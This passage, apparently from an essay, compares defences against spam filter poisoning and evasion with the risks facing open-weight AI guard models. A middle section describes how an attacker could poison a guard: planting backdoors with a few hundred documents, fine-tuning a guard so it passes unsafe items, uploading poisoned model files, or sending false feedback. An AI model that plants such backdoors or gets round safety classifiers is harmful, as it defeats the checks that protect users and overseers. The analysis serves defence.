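$$r(w)=\frac{p(w)}{p(w)+q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $q(w)$ is the share of ham messages that do. The score is 0 for a word found only in ham and 1 for a word found only in spam. Because a few examples are weak evidence, SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a default value $x$:

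$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,r(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets how much weight the default gets. To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines their scores with a statistical test into a message score from 0 to 1. With the default cutoffs, the message is ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores more than 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

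In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain a large share of the language's vocabulary. The recipient labels them as spam, and retraining raises the spam score of nearly every word in them. Careful labelling doesn't help, because the messages really are spam.

The scores of less common words change the most. In this invented example, a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages and then receives 101 attack messages containing all three words. The scores are raw, before the adjustment for rare words.

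| Word | Spam messages containing it before the attack | Ham messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| auditor | 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| timesheet | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

SpamBayes now ignores "meeting" and treats the other two words as signs of spam. An accountant's legitimate mail might contain dozens of words like these.

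Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. One version used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. They thought most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

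The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 messages of the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, which makes each attack message about 300 times as long as the average original message. A provider could easily notice messages that long, or limit how many words the filter learns from each.

To poison a filter, an attacker only needs to know what language the victim uses and that the filter trains on incoming mail. They don't need a copy of the filter or any queries to it. Keeping the filter's weights secret makes it much harder to find words that get spam past the filter, but it offers almost no protection against poisoning.

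### Blocking one expected email

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker sends the victim spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the rival's name and products. Retraining the filter on this spam greatly raises the spam scores of those words and only slightly lowers the scores of the bid's other words, so the attack can work even if the attacker guesses only some of the words.

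The researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, SpamBayes stopped classifying 60% of the targets as legitimate. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

The exact rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up. Nelson and colleagues reported that the filter misclassified the target email 32% of the time when the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words. Barreno's 2008 thesis on the same attacks, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reported nearly 100% for what looks like almost the same test. Both results support the general finding that an attacker who knows only part of an email can get it blocked.

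Barreno expected the attacks to have less effect on SpamAssassin because it combines its learned score with blocklists and handwritten rules, which poisoned training data can't change.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before the filter learns from it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), works like this:

1. Pick 20 messages at random for training and 50 for testing.
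2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new random samples, five times in all, and reject the new message if it does too much harm on average.

RONI rejected every dictionary attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The researchers called these results preliminary, and the gap might be narrower for attack messages with fewer words.

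RONI couldn't distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the test messages may not include anything like that message.

They also tried adjusting the thresholds automatically. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so a higher threshold might still separate them. This stopped SpamBayes from classifying any ham as spam, but even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data, almost all the spam became "unsure" and the user would still have had to sort through it.

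The paper drew a calm response on SpamBayes's mailing list, under the subject *interesting paper*. Mason (2008) pointed out that the attack was much like the one he had published with Stern and Shepherd, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He asked how big the messages had to be, suggested limiting how many words the filter learned from each, and thought RONI might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by instinct when he trained a filter by hand.

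Mason's experience is reasonable evidence that dictionary attacks were rare, since messages that long are hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about focused attacks, which might affect only one company. The incentives also suggest that dictionary attacks would be rare, since a spammer who ruins someone's filter helps every other spammer too, and the victim may replace it with a better one.

### False reports to Gmail

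Spammers had already poisoned some filters, possibly without meaning to. When they forged the Habeas haiku in 2004, SpamAssassin automatically trained on some of their messages as ham. The clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning comes from Gmail, where spammers attacked the labels.

Gmail's users can mark a message as spam or as not spam. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences, say that its sender reputations and learned rules "rely heavily" on users reporting spam. But many users rarely or never reported anything, and many hardly ever checked their spam folder for mistakes, so there were few honest reports that a blocked message was legitimate. If most recipients of a new kind of spam ignored it, a careless system might also count their copies as legitimate.

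Spammers could supply the missing reports themselves. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

He doesn't say whether any of them succeeded or, if so, how much spam they got through. Google would have had an obvious reason not to publicise a success. But the repeated attempts suggest that the groups thought false reports were worth the effort. False reports are a much more practical attack than Graham-Cumming's junk messages, because each one directly attaches the wrong label to real spam.

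Bursztein recommends limiting the damage by capping how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. Suppose 2,000 honest people report a campaign as spam, while a spammer uses 500 accounts to mark 100 copies each as legitimate. The false reports outnumber the honest ones by 25 to 1. If the filter counts only one report per account, the honest reports outnumber the false ones by 4 to 1. The spammer would then need more accounts, which Bursztein notes are for sale on black markets.

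He also advises comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of attacks and normal content before using it. These checks resemble RONI, but they test a whole round of retraining at once, which is more practical for a large service. Like RONI, they are weak against attacks on something the test set doesn't contain.

People also use false reports to get legitimate content blocked. Bursztein describes a black-market post on how to "use Google" against a competitor, and a group that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Neither case involved a spam filter, but both show that a provider can't assume complaints are honest.

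### How could someone poison a guard model?

An attacker could poison a safety classifier's training data, share an altered copy of the classifier, or send false feedback to a service that retrains its own copy.

Developers often train language models on public data, which outsiders can influence. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that some datasets are only lists of links, so whoever controls a linked page can change its contents after the list is published.

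An attacker may need very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share, even after they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

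Unlike a backdoor, a dictionary attack has to grow with the training set. If SpamBayes had ten times as much honest mail, the attacker would need ten times as many messages to change its word scores by the same amount. Backdoors probably differ because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so little contradicts what the model learns about it. The same thing can happen in SpamBayes, where a made-up word that appears only in a few messages labelled as ham gets a low spam score whether the filter has trained on a thousand messages or a million.

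Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching languages, and didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. More training on clean text gradually weakened the one backdoor they checked. A developer has to train a language model further to turn it into a guard, so a backdoor in the original model might not last.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a small guard based on Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. The share of unsafe test items that the guard passed as safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 92.7%, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. An outsider would struggle to supply 10% of a developer's examples, but someone who fine-tunes a guard and shares the result controls all of them.

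Altered copies are hard to recognise. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), poisoned fine-tuning made a language model misclassify security alerts, a task similar to a safety classifier's. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded poisoned model files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. The site's security scan raised no warning on the file they document. Such scans mainly check for malware, not changes in a model's behaviour.

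Zingg and colleagues note that users can detect a swapped file by comparing its hash with that of the original. This works when the file is supposed to be an exact copy of a developer's guard. But a guard that a stranger has fine-tuned is a new file, so its hash won't match the original's even if the changes are harmless.

Repairing a poisoned guard is also harder than repairing a spam filter. SpamBayes computes its scores from counts, so its owner can completely undo the effect of a bad message by subtracting it from those counts. According to Zingg and colleagues, further training doesn't reliably remove a flaw from a language model and sometimes only hides it better. But Tong and colleagues removed the backdoor in their main experiments by averaging the weights of two models. Those experiments used models that grade other models' answers, so the method may not work as well on guards.

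User feedback is the entry point most like Gmail's. A service may let users complain that the guard wrongly blocked them, then retrain on the complaints. Rightly blocked users can complain too, and a small service has fewer honest reports than Gmail to outweigh theirs. If reviewers check each complaint before the service trains on it, false reports mostly waste the reviewers' time.

### Has anyone done it?

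As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning a guard model that a service was using. The closest case involved a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated that number. The download contained malware that stole passwords, and there was no sign of a poisoned classifier, but a fake copy could be used to distribute one.

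Publishing a guard's weights helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker who has poisoned public training data can download the guard and check whether the poisoning worked. Independent researchers can also examine the guard for backdoors, although Zingg and colleagues warn that detectors often fail when the poisoning doesn't depend on a trigger.

The lack of known cases is less reassuring for guards than it was for spam filters. Users would soon complain about a filter that blocked a third of their legitimate mail, but a guard with a backdoor can behave normally until someone uses the trigger.

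## Which defences against spam lasted?

Spammers understand most of the defences that lasted. They know that providers update their filters, list bad senders and check where a message came from, but knowing this doesn't give them a clean address or a good reputation. Anyone who knew how the failed defences worked could easily get round them.

| Defence | What a spammer who knows about it still has to do | How it fared |
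|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | Keep changing the message | Still standard |
| Training on local mail | Learn about each recipient or site | Still useful, but more work to run |
| Several layers | Beat enough of them with the same message | Still standard |
| Blocklists and reputation | Keep finding clean addresses and domains | Still standard |
| Sender authentication | Use their own domain or someone's hijacked account | Now compulsory for bulk mail to the largest providers |
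| Pressure on sellers' banks | Find another bank | Hurt some sellers badly |
| Shutting down a spammers' host | Find another host | Spam recovered within months |
| Fixed word lists | Respell the words | Failed on their own |
| Exact fingerprints | Add random text | Failed on their own |
| Marks that anyone can copy | Copy the mark | Failed |
| Proof-of-work postage | Use other people's computers | Never became a standard part of email |

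### Frequent updates

Cormack mentions a common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them. He later helped measure how quickly a filter gets worse without retraining. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on progressively older months of mail and tested it on the latest month. They used mail from two people. One mailbox covered eight months and came from an English-speaking country. The other covered eleven months and belonged to someone in a French-speaking country whose legitimate mail was in both languages.

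Error here is the chance that the filter would give a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. In the English mailbox, the error rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% with training mail six or seven months old. In the bilingual mailbox, it rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025%, which could be chance.

These filters therefore aged more slowly than commonly believed. But spammers weren't targeting these two filters specifically, so the experiment measures how much spam changed in general. A spammer with a copy of an old filter could make it much less effective than this general change did.

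Updating only the spam in a filter's training data can be worse than updating nothing. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter learned to recognise recent messages instead of spam, and it misclassified far more legitimate mail. Removing the dates from the headers didn't help, because the filter could still tell new messages from old by server names, message identifiers and signs of daylight saving time. The problem mostly disappeared after they removed these as well. Anyone who relies on spam traps (bait addresses) runs this risk, because the traps supply plenty of fresh spam but no legitimate mail.

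SpamAssassin's developers used spam traps to publish new rules within hours. In *Test my auto-generated ruleset*, Mason offered users rules written by a program. Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* explains that the project's traps collected hundreds of megabytes of spam a day, from which a script extracted new rules every four hours. Users downloaded the rules with sa-update, which checked a cryptographic signature so that an attacker couldn't substitute others. Mason first called the rules experimental but later wrote that they had been "very successful" and were ready for regular use.

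Spammers could download the rules too, but a message that passed them in the morning might fail the updated rules that afternoon, especially if the first copies had reached a spam trap.

The project has since abandoned these rules and tells people not to use them. It gives no reason on its page, so the closure isn't evidence that spammers defeated the rules. Rules drawn from current spam campaigns lose their value when the updates stop, and a volunteer project may struggle to keep updating them for years, while large companies such as Proofpoint can pay people to do it.

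Speed matters most during a concentrated attack. Taylor and colleagues describe phishing campaigns against one bank's customers in which the source and content of the messages could change every hour. A filter has to adapt to these campaigns from a few examples, so Google wanted its learning methods to update continuously.

### Data that spammers can't see

Training on local mail makes it harder for spammers to predict a filter's decisions, as Graham found with his private vocabulary. The two mailboxes are another example. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed the headers and used only the text of recent messages, the error was 0.6% in the English mailbox but 0.02% in the bilingual one. They suggest that French made the difference, since most of the spam was in English. A spammer could write to this person in French, but someone mailing millions of strangers usually doesn't know which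 of them to write to in French.

Google had another reason to treat users differently. Taylor and colleagues note that some people want a newsletter that others consider spam, so no single verdict can be right for everyone.

They also describe Google's decision to hide its spam scores. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate messages that scored just high enough to be blocked, and putting the scores in message headers would help people who read Gmail in other programs. Google did neither, because spammers regularly sent test messages to see what got through, and the scores would have helped them. Proofpoint's leaked scores later showed that the worry was reasonable. But the secrecy makes it harder for honest users to correct the filter's mistakes.

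### Several layers

A filter that combines different kinds of evidence can catch a message that none of its parts would catch alone. *Spam Detection Using Web Page Content* (Ribeiro, Calais Guerra and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an email from October 2010 that contained very little text and seemed to be selling watches and bags. SpamAssassin's content rules gave it 0.001 points, far below the threshold of 5. Two blocklists, one for the sending computer and one for the link, raised the total to 3.4, still below the threshold.

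The researchers then followed the link, which led to a page selling medicine. A separate classifier rated the page 90% likely to be spam. The researchers had chosen to multiply that probability by 4, so the page added 3.6 points and brought the message's score to 7.0.

Checking the linked pages improved spam detection by up to 10% across the collection without increasing false positives. This result may overstate the method's benefit, because the spam was from 2010 but the legitimate messages came from SpamAssassin's public collection, most of which was several years older. The links in those older messages had to still work years later, so the pages may not be typical of those linked in current mail.

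Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that spammers had little reason to disguise their web pages because filters rarely read them. That would change if many filters started reading them. A spammer could show a harmless page to the filter and the real one to customers, but would still have to get the email past the filter too. This extra work for the spammer is the main benefit of adding a layer.

Suppose a content filter misses 10% of spam and a blocklist misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of spam gets past both. In practice their mistakes are often related, because a spammer who can word a message to get past the filter is also more likely to have an address that isn't on the blocklist. Even so, evading each defence takes separate work, since rewriting a message doesn't take its sender's address off the blocklist.

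Layers can also increase false positives. If any one of five layers can block a message, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of legitimate mail, users lose 0.5% of it. Adding up the layers' scores instead reduces this problem, because weak evidence from one layer can't block a message by itself. Word to the Wise, an email delivery consultancy, says modern filters judge the combination of sending address, authentication and links.

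### Blocklists and sender reputation

A blocklist is a list of internet addresses that have sent spam. A mail server can look up the address of any computer that connects to it and refuse the connection if the address is listed. Spammers can usually look up their own addresses too and see which ones are listed.

This knowledge didn't much help the operators of Storm, a large network of hijacked computers (a botnet). In 2008 computer scientists infiltrated part of Storm and checked its machines against a widely used blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam. The others typically appeared about an hour and a half after receiving instructions.

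More than three-quarters of the machines that never appeared on the list also never reported a successful delivery, so fewer than 5% of all the machines both stayed off the list and delivered anything. After a machine was listed, most email domains accepted a smaller share of its spam, though other defences may have contributed to the drop.

Blocklists last because listing a machine's address affects everything the machine sends, however well the spammer disguises it, and because defenders can add addresses automatically. They have lasted even though listed machines were cheap to replace. In 2011, criminals sold access to hijacked computers for about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia.

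Spammers' sending methods also seem to change more slowly than their wording. In the bilingual mailbox, Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that a filter that read only the headers was almost as good as one that read everything, while a filter that read only the text was the least accurate. They suggest that spammers changed what they wrote but kept sending it through similar botnets.

Reputation systems give each sender a score based on its past mail, so they can recognise good senders as well as bad ones. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes how Gmail scored domains whose identity it could verify. The score depended on how much of a domain's mail Gmail's filter or users had classified as spam. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's results. Spammy domains clustered around 0, and most good domains fell between 90 and 100.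 One of eBay's scores was 98.2, high enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

A sender can't earn a good reputation score by adding a few words to a message. But a score based partly on the filter's own verdicts can preserve the filter's mistakes. If Gmail wrongly sends a domain's mail to the spam folder, the domain's reputation falls, and more of its mail ends up there. Taylor thought users would correct this by marking the mail as legitimate, but many rarely check the spam folder.

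Spammers can also exploit someone else's reputation. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers used programs to open thousands of accounts at free email services whose mail other providers were inclined to trust. The services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, so the spammers paid people to solve the CAPTCHAs or tricked them into it.

Google didn't publish its reputation scores. In a comment on Buchheit's post, Mason said that SpamAssassin's developers would love to use such data but that the old blocklists were still the only public sources. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed that organisations pool what they know about senders. Cormack warns that shared filtering creates privacy risks and that malicious participants can manipulate it. Reputation therefore works best for a provider that already sees a large share of the world's mail, and releasing a filter's code doesn't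 give anyone else that advantage.

### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC work

Reputation is of little use if a spammer can pretend to be someone else. *A One Page Document About SPF, DKIM and DMARC and Email Domain Reputation* explains that email's original design lets anyone send mail in any domain's name. In many email programs, a user can type a different name and address into the settings.

Three standards now make this harder. They rely on DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, where the owner of a domain can publish information about it.

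**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks which computer sent the message:

1. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
2. The sending server gives a return address for error messages, which readers normally don't see.
3. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in that return address and checks whether the sending server is on it.

**DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a digital signature:

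1. The domain's owner creates two linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The sending server uses the secret key to sign the message's text and some of its headers, and names the domain that is signing.
3. The receiving server uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the parts that the signature covers.

DKIM's forerunner, DomainKeys, which the RFC Editor's *RFC 4870* sets out, also used public keys in DNS.

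SPF and DKIM don't by themselves protect the "From" address that the reader sees. As Word to the Wise explains, a sender can sign with any domain they control. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by requiring SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the one in the "From" address. The owner of the "From" domain can ask receivers to reject messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or take no action.

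Suppose a spammer owns deals.example and sends a message that appears to come from security@bank.example:

| Check | What the receiving server compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The sending server with the list for deals.example | Pass |
| DKIM | The signature with the public key for deals.example | Pass |
| DMARC | bank.example in the "From" address with deals.example | Fail |

If the bank has asked receivers to reject such messages, the spammer needs a different approach. The secret DKIM key is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because someone who has read the standard, the software and the public key still can't sign a message as the bank.

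However, the spammer can register a domain such as bank-security.example and pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC without forging anything. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, treats identifying a sender, verifying that identity and deciding whether to trust it as separate tasks. The three checks don't help a recipient decide whether to trust a sender.

Supporters of authentication expected spammers to adopt it. The contents page of *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, by Wong, lists a section for spammers whose headings are instructions to publish SPF records, sign their mail, buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to buy accreditation. eWeek argued that spammers who did this were "playing right into our hands", because a verified identity makes it easier to give them a bad reputation.

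That argument holds for a spammer who keeps the same domain, but by 2011 many domains cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk, so spammers could replace them often. Receivers can treat unfamiliar domains with suspicion, though this also hurts honest businesses that have just started sending mail.

Authentication also becomes more useful as more legitimate senders adopt it. *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (Bursztein, 2013) reported that 91.4% of legitimate mail to Gmail came from authenticated senders. If Gmail had rejected all unauthenticated mail, it would still have blocked the other 8.6% of legitimate mail.

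### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google's stricter requirements apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Their DMARC policy can be to take no action against forged mail.

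Enforcement was due to start in February 2024. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*, the deadline slipped after companies that send mail for others explained how hard it would be to meet.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. This shows that senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much spam disappeared, because some of the reduction came from legitimate senders who began authenticating their mail, and spammers can authenticate theirs too.

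The limit on complaints is harder for a spammer to meet. Someone who sends 5,000 messages to people's inboxes can receive no more than about 15 spam reports. A newsletter that people asked for can stay within that limit, but an unwanted advert for pills probably can't. The spammer can split the mail among many domains to keep each below 5,000 messages, but then has to build a reputation for each one.

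Other providers have since adopted similar rules. In May 2025 Microsoft introduced authentication requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules. Both companies publish their requirements, so spammers can find out exactly what they have to do.

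### How little did spam earn?

The researchers who infiltrated Storm also measured how many people tried to buy what it advertised. They changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site, which recorded attempted purchases without taking payment.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send in 26 days | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
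| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12 million messages, far below Cormack's rough figure of one response in 10,000. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the usual price, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers, who had infiltrated only about 1.5% of the network, estimated that all of Storm's pharmacy spam earned around $7,000 a day.

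Filters partly explain the low response. The researchers added their own test accounts to the mailing lists, and Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. These figures come from one campaign, and the researchers warned against using them to rank the providers or estimate what other spam earned.

With margins this thin, a defence can make spam unprofitable without stopping every message. A new layer that halves the number of messages reaching inboxes roughly halves the spammer's income, while most of the costs stay the same. This doesn't apply to criminals who can make thousands of dollars from one victim.

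### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a Washington Post investigation into its customers. McColo hosted the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. The hijacked computers in these botnets kept running but could no longer receive instructions.

Spamhaus, which runs several blocklists, saw attempted spam fall by about 60%. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from sites that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it.

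Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar pattern at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The number of messages stopped by blocklists fell by a larger percentage than total spam did. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. The shutdown had mainly removed spam that was easy to catch, so a customer behind a good filter may hardly have noticed.

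Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise again two weeks after the McColo shutdown and returned to its earlier level in about four months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that the volume had recovered, though it had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent spam. Spammers lost money during those months, but they could rent servers elsewhere.

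### Banks

Banks were harder for sellers to replace than web servers or domains. Researchers bought goods from sites that spam advertised and traced the payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported their main result and called this reliance on a few banks an important bottleneck for spammers. A seller could get a new web server almost immediately and a new domain for under a dollar, but opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

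Companies whose products the sites counterfeited acted on this. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that Visa and MasterCard prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A trademark owner can make a test purchase, identify the merchant's bank and complain to the card network. The network then warns the bank that it may face fines, and the bank investigates the merchant.

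The researchers followed what happened when sellers stopped using particular merchant accounts, with and without a complaint:

| Result of the next purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive because the old bank could keep money it had held back to cover disputed payments, sometimes more than $1 million. Sellers of pirated software suffered most. One software company complained about every new account it found, and 6 of the 16 accounts (38%) had no successful replacement. The sample is small, but messages on the sellers' forums also described programs closing.

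The companies chose which sellers to complain about, so the two columns aren't a controlled comparison. Some pharmacy programs also adapted by telephoning new customers before accepting an order, which made undercover purchases harder.

Even if spammers read this research, they still needed a bank to take payments. But Virus Bulletin pointed out that much spam doesn't sell anything directly. Spammers who steal passwords, for example, have no merchant account to close.

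### Word lists, fingerprints and marks of good conduct

Fixed word lists failed as a main defence because spammers could easily respell the words. A suspicious word can still be useful evidence in a larger filter, as the long-lived "My Wife, Jody" rule was, but blocking every message that contains one also blocks legitimate mail.

Exact fingerprints failed for a similar reason, since hash-busters were cheap to add, but later methods that match near-duplicates revived the idea.

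The Habeas haiku failed because spammers could copy it and the courts were too slow to stop them. A mark is safer if each sender gets a different one and the issuer can cancel it. Paid delivery services tried to offer something like this. After a report that five large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Buchheit objected that a reputation system could provide the same benefit without penalising charities, mailing lists and new companies that couldn't afford to pay.

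Goodmail, the best-known company that charged senders to certify their email, closed in 2011. It failed commercially, and its closure isn't evidence that spammers had learned to forge its marks. Payment also shows only that a sender has money, while a good reputation shows that recipients haven't objected to the sender's earlier mail.

### Proof-of-work postage

Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that sending an email should require computing time rather than money. In a typical scheme, the sender's computer has to find a number that, when combined with details of the message, produces a hash beginning with a set number of binary zeros. It can only find one by guessing, and each additional zero doubles the expected number of guesses, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. An ordinary person would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need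 many computers.

The proof-of-work scheme is completely public and does not depend on keeping the puzzle secret. But Laurie and Clayton (2004) found in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that no level of difficulty would stop spammers without also stopping many legitimate senders.

Two calculations of how hard the puzzle would need to be gave similar answers. One found the difficulty that would make spam unprofitable for someone who bought their own computers. The other found the difficulty that would limit how much spam criminals could send from hijacked computers, whose processing time costs them nothing.

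Laurie and Clayton then compared possible limits with the amount of mail that real computers sent. A puzzle that takes 49 seconds limits a computer to about 1,750 messages a day, and one that takes almost six minutes limits it to 250. Most legitimate senders would be well within either limit, since 93.5% sent fewer than 75 messages a day, but 1.56% sent more than 250 and would exceed the lower limit.

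The hourly figures were worse. A hijacked computer can work on puzzles all night, but people send most of their mail during the day. At 250 messages a day, a computer can send only about 11 an hour, and 13% of the legitimate senders exceeded that rate. Some were mailing lists, which recipients could exempt, but others weren't.

Laurie and Clayton concluded that some spammers earned enough per sale to buy the computers they needed to solve the puzzles, and that hijacked machines made it impractical to use puzzles to restrict spam to 1% of email. Their figures are based on 2004 computers and prices, but faster hardware wouldn't solve the problem, because spammers can hijack faster computers too. A receiver could set easier puzzles for senders with good reputations, but this would require a reputation system, which can identify many spammers without puzzles.

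### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky, a security company, classified a little under half of the email traffic it monitored in 2024 and 2025 as spam. In the 2000s, Cormack described the vast majority of traffic as spam, so the share has probably fallen. But such estimates depend on whose mail a company sees and whether it counts messages that blocklists have already stopped, as the different reports about McColo showed.

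Most users see very little of this spam. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, up to about 15 million a day still get through. Google can count only the spam it eventually recognises, and the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much legitimate mail Gmail blocks by mistake.

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo keep their main filters private, so the success of email filtering is poor evidence that a provider can safely publish its whole filter. It is better evidence that parts of the system can be public, since SPF, DKIM and many blocklists have kept working for years while spammers could study them. But these usually operate alongside private filters and private data about senders, so nobody knows how well they would work alone.

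Much of what still gets past filters doesn't look like bulk mail. In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment. The message may contain no link or attachment and may go to only one person. If the criminal sends it from the supplier's own hacked account, it will also pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC and benefit from the supplier's good reputation. In 2024, victims told the FBI's internet crime centre that they had lost $2.77 billion to this kind of fraud.

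## What has the open release of guard models shown so far?

Public guard models have become common, and some companies run them in live services, but developers update them far less often than email providers update spam filters. In independent tests, the models often did badly on unfamiliar material. There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a public guard model to prepare an attack on a live service.

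### The public guards

At least six families of guard models have public weights. These appear to be the newest versions as of late 2026:

| Family | Developer | Newest version | Released | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | April 2025 | Text and images, by fixed categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | ShieldGemma 2 (4 billion) | By April 2025 | Images, by fixed categories |
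| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Three sizes (0.6 to 8 billion) | September 2025 | Text in 119 languages, by fixed categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Two sizes (20 and 120 billion) | October 2025 | Text, by the service's own policy |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 (8 billion) | April 2026 | Text, for harm and for errors such as invented facts |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Shieldstral 1.0 (3 billion) | August 2026 | Text and images, by the service's own policy |

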